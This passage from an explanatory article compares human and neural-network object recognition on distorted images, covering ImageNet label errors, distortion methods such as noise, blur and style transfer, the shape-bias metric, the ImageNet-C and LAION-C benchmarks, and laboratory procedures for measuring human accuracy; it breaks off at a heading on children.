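# Human vision as the benchmark for recognising distorted images, and human agreement as the ceiling for matching human errors

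## Why machine vision is compared with human vision

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as bird, chair or truck. The programs that do this are usually deep neural networks, which learn from many labelled photographs. Researchers in computer vision and psychology test these networks on photographs degraded with noise, blur or filters, and compare the networks' answers with people's. Engineers use the human results as a standard of robustness, meaning how well recognition holds up as the picture gets worse. Psychologists use them to judge whether a network is a good model of human vision.

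An experimenter can add noise to a grey photograph of a bird by shifting the brightness of every pixel up or down by a random amount within fixed bounds. When the bounds are narrow, the picture looks grainy but anyone can recognise the bird. As they widen, the bird becomes harder to see, until only grain remains. At each step, an observer, which in this field can mean a person or a model, chooses among sixteen categories. A good observer should almost always be right on the clean photograph, but nobody can do better on the last one than a blind guess, which succeeds one time in sixteen (6.25 percent). There is no obvious pass mark for the steps in between, so 40 percent correct at a middling level of noise might be a poor result or a remarkable one.

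In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues measured recognition at one such intermediate level of noise. People named 45.6 percent of the noisy pictures correctly. A network trained on clean colour photographs scored 6.2 percent, which is no better than guessing, while a network of the same design trained on pictures with this type of noise scored 80.3 percent. A score of 40 percent would therefore look excellent compared with the first network and poor compared with the second, because of the difference in their training data.

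### Training data and test data

Developers train a network on one set of labelled images, then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a test set they kept back. Usually both sets come from the same source and are collected by the same procedure. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID), and the test images are in-distribution. Test images are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ systematically from the training images but the right answer has not changed. For example, a photograph of a bird still shows a bird after noise is added. Whether an image is OOD depends on the training set, so the noisy photograph would be OOD for a network trained on clean photographs but in-distribution for one trained on noisy ones.

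For a long time researchers compared machines with people in-distribution, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reported that a trained annotator beat the best network by about 1.7 percent, and predicted that people would soon stay ahead only through "significant effort, expertise, and time". The claims of superhuman accuracy that followed in 2015 were premature. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people on the full list of categories, and only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), two models passed that person's score of 97.4 percent, although the person kept a slight lead on inanimate objects.

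By then, outscoring people on ImageNet was weak evidence about vision, because much of the remaining difficulty was specialist knowledge. All five people in the study by Shankar and colleagues scored 97 percent or more on ImageNet's 590 categories of inanimate objects and made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dogs. Many of the labels are also wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) checked the 50,000 images normally used to report ImageNet accuracy and found errors in about 12 percent of the original labels, including the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the images have more than one valid label. EVA-02, the strongest classifier they tested, scores about 91 percent with either the old or the corrected labels, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 rises from 72.5 to 77.6 percent with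 the corrected ones. Classifiers trained on ImageNet seem to have learned its labelling habits, including its mistakes, whereas a person who hasn't learned them would sometimes be marked wrong for a correct answer.

Training and test images from one source also share accidental regularities, which a network can exploit. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), part of the models' accuracy seems to come from features peculiar to ImageNet that people do not notice. A good check is to test models on new photographs collected by the original method. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could, and the accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. When Shankar and colleagues compared the two sets again, accepting any valid label, the models still lost 5 to 8 points,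 while each of the five people scored within one point of their result on the original set. So a model could match a person on the original photographs and do worse than that person on similar new ones.

Results like these led researchers to test models on images that are deliberately out-of-distribution. One way to make such images is to apply a distortion (many papers call it a corruption), which is a controlled change, such as noise or blur, that leaves the correct label unchanged. The images are out-of-distribution only if the distortion is missing from the training data, and recent models have often been trained on images that contain it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a very large collection of images scraped from the web, and easily found pictures with the kinds of blur, noise and compression damage that an older benchmark had treated as unfamiliar. A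 model trained on such a collection may do well on the older benchmark because it generalises or because it was trained on similar pictures, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Li and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark from six highly artificial distortions.

### What the human measurements are for

Researchers can safely assume that people nearly always recognise everyday objects in clean photographs, but not in distorted ones, so they have to measure human accuracy on those. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, gave this as a reason for testing 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, now known as the model-vs-human benchmark. If a network scores 20 percent on heavily blurred pictures, its developers need to know whether the objects are still recognisable. Human accuracy above chance shows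 that they are, but accuracy at chance leaves the question open. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that people scored above chance in 54 of 65 conditions from the benchmark, where a condition is one type of distortion at one strength. With uniform noise, people beat chance at a width of 0.60 but not at 0.90.

People's failure to recognise an image is much weaker evidence about whether it can be recognised than their success. The noise-trained network that scored 80.3 percent where people scored 45.6 was using information in pictures that many people could not recognise. Li and colleagues tested this more deliberately. They took a network that scored 24.6 percent on photographs covered in pasted image patches and trained it further on pictures with the same distortions, which raised its score to 67.4 percent. They suspect that it used cues that people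 do not use, but the information was still in the pictures. Human scores therefore give only a lower bound on what is recognisable in an image.

The human data also serve as evidence that a recognition system can cope with at least some disturbances for which nobody prepared it. People recognise objects through rain and snow, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that someone who has never stood in a shower of confetti can still make out what is going on at a carnival parade. The networks in their 2018 experiments lacked this ability. One that they had trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, the kind applied to the bird, even though the two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight kinds of image at once still reached only about 11 to 14 percent accuracy on the noise left out of training. Developers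 cannot train on every possible distortion, so a driverless car will eventually meet one that was not in its training.

The third use is in psychology and neuroscience, where researchers test networks as models of human recognition. People can identify an object in the centre of their view within a single fixation of the eyes, in less than 200 milliseconds. Vision scientists call this core object recognition. Because it is so fast, many of them think that it depends mainly on one forward sweep of signals through the visual areas of the brain, with little time for feedback. A standard classification network also works in one forward sweep, through layers of simple units, which is part of why researchers have proposed such networks as models. A network is a drastic simplification of a brain, but it can still be a good model if it captures the behaviour that matters. Experimenters can check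 whether it does by giving people and networks the same pictures.

These uses conflict once a machine does better than people. If a network can read noisy pictures that no human can, an engineer is pleased, but a psychologist counts the result against the network as a theory of human vision, because such a theory should fail where people fail. Li and colleagues, whose best models match or beat their best human participants, describe such models as "super-human (in other words, less human-like)".

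One objection to the comparison is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people. The term describes images that differ from the training data, but people learn to see over a lifetime of varied experience that nobody has recorded, so there is no fixed set to compare a test image with. Xu and colleagues raise this objection by asking which of a row of distorted pictures would be out-of-distribution for a human being. They then redefine the term for people by its effect, measuring how far human accuracy in each condition drops below accuracy on undistorted pictures. A large drop means a hard condition, whatever the participants have seen in their lives. This scale lets experimenters compare the difficulty of blur and noise, which otherwise have no common unit.

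The reply seems right that human accuracy can serve as a measure of difficulty, which is enough for deciding which pictures are worth testing a model on. But it does not support the stronger claim that people generalise to unfamiliar input better than machines do, because a drop in accuracy does not show whether the input was unfamiliar. That claim needs a separate argument for each distortion, since most people have seen snow and dim light, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory has seen some of the filters and scrambling procedures used in these experiments. Outsiders also cannot say with confidence what is new to a model that a company has trained on a vast private dataset. Geirhos and colleagues conceded in 2021 that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is blurry for such models.

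### How many errors, and which ones

Accuracy answers the question of how many images an observer gets right. It leaves open which ones. Suppose a person and two models classify the same ten pictures:

| Observer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
| Model A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
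| Model B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |

All three have the same accuracy. Model A and the person are both right or both wrong on eight of the ten pictures. Model B and the person never match in this way, because Model B gets right only the pictures that the person gets wrong. Two observers who each got half the pictures right, and whose errors were unrelated, would match on about five. Judged by the last column alone, both models would seem to imitate the person equally well.

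Such extreme opposition is possible only because the accuracies are so low. Two observers who are each right 95 percent of the time must both be right on at least 90 percent of the images, even if they never get the same image wrong. Differences are therefore hard to find on clean photographs, where errors are rare. For the same reason, error consistency, the usual measure of shared errors, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two accuracies.

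Real data show milder versions of the same thing. Of the 2,000 photographs in Shankar and colleagues' comparison, all five people got the same ten wrong, which showed nine dogs and a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two photographs, both of dogs, were on both lists. Lists of ten and 27 drawn at random from 2,000 would rarely overlap at all, so people and models did find some of the same photographs hard. They can differ more on distorted pictures. *Do machines see like humans?* (Geirhos, 2022) describes standard networks that got some images wrong that every human observer got right, and got others right that every human observer got wrong.

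In 1964, before neural networks of this kind existed, the hearing researcher David Green argued that perception research should aim to predict a person's response to each individual stimulus. He expected accuracy to become a poor measure once models improved. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this idea to images by comparing human errors with those of CORnet-S, a network whose designers had presented it as the best current model of the primate brain's object recognition pathway. Its errors overlapped with human errors only slightly more than expected by chance, but overlapped heavily with those of ResNet-50, an ordinary network that was not designed as a model of the brain.

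Shared errors do not prove a shared method. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list in different ways but always return the same result. They consider similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for concluding that two observers use a similar strategy. Comparing errors can therefore rule out a model as an account of human vision more easily than it can confirm one.

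Papers in this field often call a model "aligned" with humans when its decisions resemble theirs. Xu and colleagues, for example, use the term "error alignment". In AI safety, "aligned" usually means that a system pursues the goals people intend for it. A classifier can have trouble with the same blurred photographs as people do without being aligned in this second sense.

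## How the distorted images are made and graded

Most of the images in the model-vs-human benchmark were made with methods from Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 experiments, which altered ImageNet photographs in twelve ways. Each alteration weakens some kinds of information and leaves others intact. If an observer's accuracy drops, they were probably using information the distortion removed, or were misled by something it added.

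### Spatial frequency and blur

Mathematically, a greyscale picture is a sum of many patterns of smooth light and dark stripes, each with its own width and direction. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats over a given distance. Low frequencies contain the coarse layout, such as a pale bird against a dark hedge, and high frequencies contain the feathers, the twigs and the sharpness of the outline. Each pattern also has an amplitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which is their position. The Fourier transform calculates these amplitudes and phases from a picture, and its inverse reconstructs the picture from them.

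Low-pass filtering removes fine detail, or in everyday language blurs the picture. The program replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, using weights from the Gaussian function:

G(x, y) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the pixel, and σ, the standard deviation, sets the width of the blur in pixels. The filter multiplies the amplitude of a pattern that repeats f times per pixel by exp(−2π²σ²f²), so fine patterns lose much more amplitude than coarse ones. At σ = 3, a pattern that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 96 percent of its amplitude, one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps half, and one that repeats every 4 pixels almost disappears. The pictures in this experiment were 224 pixels wide, and σ went up to 40.

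Blur removes surface texture first, but it also softens outlines. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects on 800 ImageNet photographs. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, long the standard type of image classifier.) Blurring at σ = 2 reduced the paper's texture index to 35 percent of its original value and its shape index to 66 percent. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly over neighbouring pixels of similar colour, preserved 80 percent of the shape but also left 52 percent of the texture. None of the five smoothing filters tested removed texture without damaging shape.

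High-pass filtering removes the broad areas of light and dark and leaves thin outlines and fine texture. The program subtracts a blurred copy from the original and adds back an even grey. Unlike with blur, a smaller σ makes the picture harder to recognise. At σ = 0.4 the blurred copy is nearly identical to the original, so subtracting it leaves almost nothing.

### Contrast, noise and scrambling

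Contrast reduction moves all brightness values towards the middle. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the new value is c × old value + (1 − c)/2, where c is the contrast that remains. At 10 percent contrast, all values lie between 0.45 and 0.55. This weakens the whole signal without moving outlines or changing the balance of coarse and fine detail. Ordinary image files store only 256 levels of brightness, so at 1 percent contrast only three or four greys are left and rounding destroys some of the picture. The file format also affects accuracy, which rose by an average of 2.68 percentage points when Geirhos and colleagues repeated the contrast experiment with three people, using files without lossy compression.

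For uniform noise, Geirhos and colleagues explain that the program first converts the photograph to grey and cuts its contrast to 30 percent, then adds a random number between −w and w to each pixel. The lower contrast keeps brightness values between 0.35 and 0.65, so the noise can shift them by up to 0.35 in either direction without passing black or white. The program clips 17.2 percent of pixels to pure black or white at w = 0.60 and 44.4 percent at w = 0.90. Even the "zero noise" picture is grey and low in contrast, so comparing a noisy picture with the colour original combines the effects of removing colour, reducing contrast and adding noise. The noise is about equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas the amplitudes in photographs fall as frequency rises, so it obscures fine detail before large shapes.

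Two other manipulations work directly on the Fourier transform. Phase noise shifts each striped pattern by a random angle of up to w degrees without changing its amplitude. Outlines exist only because many patterns line up in one place, so they fade as w grows. At 180 degrees the positions are random, and the picture keeps only its overall mix of coarse and fine patterns and their directions. Power equalisation keeps the phases but gives every picture the average amplitudes of the whole test set. This preserves outlines but removes whatever an observer could learn from a picture's particular mix of frequencies.

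Eidolons are pictures whose content has been shifted out of place by a software toolbox. A setting called reach, from 1 to 128, controls how strong the distortion is. A second setting, coherence, controls how much local structure survives when the overall layout breaks up. Geirhos and colleagues made three series, with coherence at 1.0 (Eidolon I), 0.3 (Eidolon II) and 0 (Eidolon III). They chose 0.3 because its results looked about halfway between the other two.

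Rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves the pixels without altering them, so the only cue it removes is the object's usual upright position. Of the last two of the twelve manipulations, one removes colour and the other replaces each colour with its opposite at the same brightness.

### Pictures without texture, or with the wrong one

The benchmark's other five sets separate an object's shape from its surface texture. The sketches are drawings, so they have no undistorted originals. The edge and silhouette pictures come from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds. For the edge pictures, a program draws thin black lines where brightness changes sharply. This removes colour, shading and surface texture, but lines inside the object, such as the spokes of a wheel, can remain.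 A silhouette fills the object with black, so only the outer contour remains. The researchers checked every silhouette by hand, because no simple rule would fill in a car wheel but leave the hole in a doughnut.

Stylised images keep an object's shape but replace its texture. Style transfer creates them by repainting a photograph with the surface patterns of a randomly chosen painting. To check that the original texture was gone, Geirhos and colleagues trained networks that could combine evidence only from patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Such a network's top five predictions included the right category for 70.0 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs but 10.0 percent of stylised ones, so small patches of a stylised picture contain little information about the object.

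The same technique can also combine two categories, for instance by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of these texture–shape conflict images from the 160 objects and 48 textures, with five images for each pairing of the sixteen shape categories with the sixteen texture categories. They left out the 80 in which both cues pointed to the same category. Neither answer is wrong for the remaining 1,200, and an observer's choices give a score called shape bias:

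shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that name either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 percent for people and 22.1 percent for ResNet-50, and this difference made the images famous as evidence that people and networks recognise objects differently.

Shape bias doesn't measure accuracy, because it leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that correctly identifies the shape on 8 percent of the images and the texture on 2 percent has a shape bias of 80 percent, the same as one that identifies them on 80 and 20 percent. The first model gives neither answer on 90 percent of the images. A model's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. Kim and colleagues found the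 score misleading in this way when they stored the weights of trained networks at lower and lower numerical precision. Accuracy on normal photographs fell, yet the standard test showed a growing preference for shape. On the researchers' own images, which show one cue at a time, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

The list of permitted answers also affects the measured shape bias. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the networks named the shape on an average of 4 percent of conflict images and the texture on 21 percent. When the same networks chose from a restricted list for the same images, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. A shape bias computed from these averages would rise from 16 percent to 40 percent.

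The images are also a problem. Geirhos and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture. Agreement between people was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People may therefore choose the shape partly because they can't tell what the texture is. This would also fit a control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias.

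Burgert and colleagues add that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so a network receives more texture than shape. They also note that participants in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons. Good evidence supports the point about the background. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the surroundings white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture raised the scores of ordinary networks as much as training on stylised images did. A network's shape bias thus depends partly on how much of the picture the texture fills.

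Burgert and colleagues remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after a bilateral filter reduced the texture in the images, but only 28 percent after the images were cut into a 6 × 6 grid and the pieces shuffled. They conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. But by their indices, the filter leaves about half of the texture, while the shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The result might have been different if the images had lost equal amounts of both.

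### Comparing one distortion with another

It is generally hard to match different distortions in strength because their strengths have no common unit. The table shows the settings for six distortions and, for each, the mildest level at which Xu and colleagues could not show that people did better than chance.

| Distortion | What the setting measures | Mildest to strongest | People at chance from |
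| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform noise | Largest change to a pixel | 0.03 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contrast reduction | Percent of contrast left | 50 to 1 | 1 |
| Low-pass filtering | σ in pixels | 1 to 40 | 40 |
| High-pass filtering | σ in pixels | 3 to 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Phase noise | Largest shift in degrees | 30 to 180 | No level |
| Eidolon I | Reach | 1 to 128 | 128 |

Xu and colleagues found that blur with σ = 5, high-pass filtering with σ = 1 and an Eidolon I with a reach of 8 are about equally hard for people, but the settings alone don't show this. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) took an early approach to this problem by estimating the distortion strength at which each observer is right half the time. This works for comparing a person with a network on noise, but not for comparing noise with blur.

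ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness to distortion, grades networks against a reference model. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen distortions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. For each distortion, they added up a network's error rates over the five strengths and divided the total by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. ResNet-50's error was 57 percent of AlexNet's for changes in brightness, 89 percent for frosted-glass blur, and 76.7 percent on average over all fifteen distortions.

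The choice of reference model can change which network has the better average score, although Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do". It cannot change the order for a single distortion, because every network's errors are divided by the same number. But suppose that network X gets 20 percent of brightened images and 60 percent of noisy ones wrong, and network Y gets 30 and 50 percent wrong. If the reference model's error rates are 40 and 80 percent, X has the better average, at 62.5 percent against 68.75. If they are 80 and 40 percent, Y has the better average, at 81.25 percent against 87.5. Xu and colleagues object for this sort of reason that the scale depends on the peculiarities of one network.

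Their own remedy is to grade each condition by its effect on people. They first convert accuracy, a, into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)). This stretches the top of the scale, where the scores for undistorted pictures bunch together. Their difficulty score is then:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on undistorted images) / standard deviation of logit accuracy on undistorted images

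Suppose that people score 90 percent on undistorted pictures and 70 percent on blurred ones, and that the standard deviation of the undistorted logits is 0.4. The logits are 2.20 and 0.85, and dividing their difference of −1.35 by 0.4 gives a Δ of about −3.4. In the real data, the undistorted logits had a mean of 2.14 (about 89 percent correct) and a standard deviation of 0.28. With those values, an accuracy of 70 percent gives a Δ of about −4.6, and random guessing among sixteen categories gives about −17.

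Xu and colleagues subtract the same mean and divide by the same standard deviation in every condition, so Δ ranks the conditions exactly as mean logit accuracy does. Δ is better than a reference model here because it uses human performance as the standard, and human performance is the subject of the comparison. Δ still depends on who took part and how long they saw each picture. With only four people per condition, one weak participant can noticeably shift a score.

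Xu and colleagues then looked for natural groups among the scores by fitting a mixture of bell curves to them. Two standard statistical criteria both favoured four curves, which they treat as four regimes:

- Reference: pictures with no distortion, or so little that people do about as well as usual.
- Near-OOD: conditions with a moderate loss of accuracy.
- Far-OOD: conditions in which accuracy falls steeply, at rates that differ between distortions.
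- Extreme-OOD: conditions in which people do no better than chance.

The far-OOD group has the least certain boundaries, because few conditions fall in it and their scores are widely spread. Testing more distortion levels in this range could well move those boundaries.

The error comparison excludes the extreme-OOD conditions. When people are guessing, they get pictures right by chance, so a model could match their errors only by chance. Averaging these conditions with the others would lower every model's agreement with people for a reason unrelated to how the model sees. The model-vs-human benchmark applies a stricter rule, dropping any condition in which people average less than 20 percent accuracy. It therefore excludes blur with σ = 15, at which people still do better than chance. Neither rule suits an engineer who wants to know what a model can recognise even where people have to guess.

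### Distortions for models trained on the web

A scale of human difficulty does not show whether a distortion is new to a model. To keep the fifteen distortions in ImageNet-C new to models, Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on them and asked anyone who did to say so clearly. This rule made sense when developers trained on ImageNet, but it cannot work for models trained on images scraped from the web, where blur, noise and compression damage are common. Li and colleagues also cite evidence that some training methods had raised ImageNet-C scores only because the altered images they used resembled the test images.

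LAION-C, the replacement that Li and colleagues built, applies six distortions at five strengths to photographs from sixteen categories.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Mildest | Strongest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Pieces of other photographs with a similar average colour replace square tiles | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Glitched | Rectangular regions slide sideways and the colour channels drift apart | 4 regions, moved by 8% of the width | 20 regions, moved by 200% |
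| Vertical lines | Short coloured strokes in vertical columns replace the image | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover the object | 150 shapes, 62% of the object hidden | 1,000 shapes, 93% hidden |
| Stickers | Small squares cut from other photographs cover the object | 100 squares, 66% hidden | 1,200 squares, 92% hidden |
| Luminance checkerboard | Cells of a 14 × 14 grid become alternately lighter and darker | A change of 50 on a scale of 255 | A change of 150 to 255 |

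Mosaics and stickers add misleading detail from other objects, so an observer has to consider the whole picture. Glitches and vertical lines destroy texture. Geometric shapes test whether an observer can mentally complete a partly hidden object, and the checkerboard tests whether it can adjust to local lighting.

Li and colleagues' numerical evidence that these pictures are less familiar is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the calculation compares the averages (μ) and covariances (Σ) of the two sets:

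FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two sets' average features. The second measures how differently the features vary in the two sets, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION, the web collection, was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is further from typical web images, but it is weak evidence that models have never seen anything like it. Li and colleagues give no distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, so we don't know how much of the 40 or the 70 comes from distortion. A picture that is nine-tenths covered will probably have unusual features even if such pictures are common, so the distance reflects the strength of the distortion as well as its novelty. Most importantly, FID compares whole collections. If one picture in ten thousand on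 the web were a photomosaic or a piece of glitch art, the averages would barely move, but a model trained on 400 million images would have seen 40,000 of them. Such pictures certainly exist, and the glitch distortion was inspired by a public program for making them. Searching LAION for mosaics and glitches would be a more direct test, but Li and colleagues describe a search only for the older distortions.

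They also argue that the distortions are unfamiliar to models because models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. But they chose the distortion strengths so that either people or a standard network would fall to chance at the top level, so the difficulty was there by design. Their experiment with further training is more informative. Training a large web-trained network on the six distortions raised its accuracy on the strongest vertical-line pictures from 19.4 to 90.0 percent, and on the strongest mosaics from 14.7 to 47.7 percent. Lack of practice therefore explains most of the network's trouble with the lines, as one would expect if that distortion was unfamiliar, but much of its difficulty with the mosaics remained after training.

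## How human recognition is measured

A person's score on distorted pictures depends on how long they see each one, how they have to answer, and who they are. Many of the human scores in this field come from one laboratory procedure, which Geirhos and colleagues described in 2018 and followed closely in 2021 for the model-vs-human benchmark.

### One trial

The participant sits in a dark room in front of a monitor. In 2018 a chin rest kept the head still, and each trial took 2.2 seconds:

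1. A small square appears in the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds.
2. The picture replaces it for 200 milliseconds.
3. A patch of noise covers the same place for 200 milliseconds.
4. Sixteen icons appear for 1,500 milliseconds, and the participant clicks on one.

The square draws the eyes to the centre so that the picture falls on the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The picture is small for the same reason. It spans 3 degrees of visual angle, or about 5.6 centimetres at the 2021 viewing distance of 107 centimetres.

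The short display limits people to roughly a single glance. For comparison, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) estimate in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* that an adult looking at a picture fixates on one spot for an average of 292 milliseconds before moving on.

The noise patch, called a mask, prevents people from continuing to work from an after-image once the picture has gone. Its amplitudes fall as spatial frequency rises, as in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues used it to limit signals from later stages of the visual system back to earlier ones. Standard networks lack this feedback. They strengthened the mask partway through the 2018 study, so even those twelve experiments did not all follow the same procedure.

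Participants have to guess if they are unsure. They can change their answer within the 1.5 seconds, and the last click counts. A trial without a click counts as an error, and 1.91 percent of trials in 2018 had no click. A network always answers, so this rule puts people at a disadvantage of up to two percentage points in accuracy.

The sixteen answers are five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Psychologists call these entry-level categories, the names people give most naturally. For example, someone who sees a German shepherd will usually say "dog".

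### From 1,000 classes to sixteen

A network trained on ImageNet gives a probability for each of 1,000 classes. To convert these into one of the sixteen answers, researchers use WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a German shepherd is a kind of dog. They use it to assign 227 of the classes to the sixteen categories and ignore the rest. Even if "teapot" has the highest probability, the network's answer is therefore one of the sixteen, as a person's would be.

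In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues added up a network's class probabilities within each category and took the category with the highest total. In 2021 they averaged the probabilities instead, as did Li and colleagues for LAION-C, which has its own list of sixteen categories. The choice can change the answer. Suppose that, given a blurred image of an elephant, a network assigns 10 percent to each of two elephant classes and 0.3 percent to each of 100 dog breeds. Summing gives "dog", with 30 percent against 20 for elephant, while averaging gives "elephant", with 10 percent against 0.3 for dog.

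The argument for averaging comes from Bayes' rule. Write p(c | x) for the probability that the network gives to class c when it sees picture x. If all classes were equally common in training, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c), the probability of that picture given the class. In the experiment the sixteen categories are equally common instead. If the n classes within a category K are also equally common, then:

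p(K | x) ∝ (1/n) · Σ p(x | c) ∝ (1/n) · Σ p(c | x)

where the sums run over the classes in K. The right-hand side is the average. Summing leaves out the division by n, and so keeps an expectation from training that dogs are far more common than elephants.

Averaging, which Geirhos and colleagues call the optimal mapping, is optimal only if the network's probabilities are accurate, and on distorted pictures they often aren't. The group found in 2018 that all three of their networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels of uniform noise and eidolon distortion, when they should have become less certain. Averaging still seems the better choice, since it at least removes the advantage of the large categories.

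The researchers could instead have retrained the last layer of each network with sixteen outputs, but they decided against this because the training settings could affect the result. In ShuffleNet, a small network, more than half of the parameters are in that layer.

### Few people, many trials

The 2021 data consist of 85,120 trials from 90 people, or about 950 trials each. Twelve of the image sets were adapted from the 2018 study, and for each of these, four people classified 1,120 or 1,280 pictures apiece. Between five and ten people classified each of the other five sets. Psychologists call this a small-N design, where N is the number of participants. Researchers measure each person precisely and treat each additional person as a repetition of the experiment.

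The usual alternative is crowdsourcing, in which hundreds of people each do a few trials on their own computers. Geirhos and colleagues preferred the laboratory because they could control the timing to the millisecond, calibrate the screen, fix the viewing distance and test everyone's eyesight beforehand. They also note that other tasks or children may distract online participants. This control is essential for some distortions. For example, a picture at 3 percent contrast contains only a few neighbouring shades of grey, which an uncalibrated screen might show as a single shade.

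A small-N design provides little information about how much people differ. Each experiment in the 2018 paper had between three and six participants, all students aged 19 to 28. One was an author of the paper, who took part in all the experiments except those with eidolons. The data are good evidence of what a few motivated young adults with normal eyesight can do, but much poorer evidence about people in general. The number of trials also limits precision, which matters most for the agreement scores.

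Comparing errors between people also requires several people to see the same pictures. If Anna fails to recognise a bird in a noisy picture that Ben never saw, nobody can tell whether Ben would have failed too. In 2018 the program drew a separate random selection for each participant from more than 213,000 photographs, so two people seldom saw the same one. This was sensible for measuring accuracy, because an unlucky selection would affect only one person, but it rules out any useful measure of agreement between people. Geirhos and colleagues also considered these data unsuitable for comparing people with machines picture by picture, so in 2021 they collected new data, showing everyone in an experiment the same images.

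LAION-C does not provide human–human agreement either. Its 19 participants each did an average of 600 trials, with pictures drawn from a set of more than 130,000 distorted ones. Li and colleagues use the responses to compare people with models.

### Longer viewing and better people

Li and colleagues showed participants each picture for 2.5 seconds, then gave them 2 seconds to answer. The viewing time was more than twelve times as long as in the model-vs-human experiments, and long enough to move the eyes around the picture several times. The two benchmarks therefore measure different human abilities, and their human scores aren't directly comparable. The longer viewing time should help people, so when a model beats them on LAION-C, lack of time is a less plausible explanation.

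Li and colleagues also use a different human score. The model-vs-human benchmark compares a model with every participant and averages the results, whereas the main LAION-C comparison is between the best person in each condition and the best model. They argue that some older models would lower the average, which is a good reason not to average the models but doesn't justify using only the best person's score.

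The best person's score in each condition reflects luck as well as skill. If the 600 trials per person were spread evenly over the 30 conditions, each person would see only 20 pictures per condition. If 19 people all had a true accuracy of 50 percent, the highest score among them after 20 pictures each would average about 70 percent. Luck raises the models' scores much less, because the full set has 4,368 pictures per condition. The comparison therefore favours people, which strengthens the result where the best model still scores higher, as it does by a wide margin on three of the six distortions. Luck may partly explain the conditions where the best person scores higher, such as the strongest vertical lines.

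### Children

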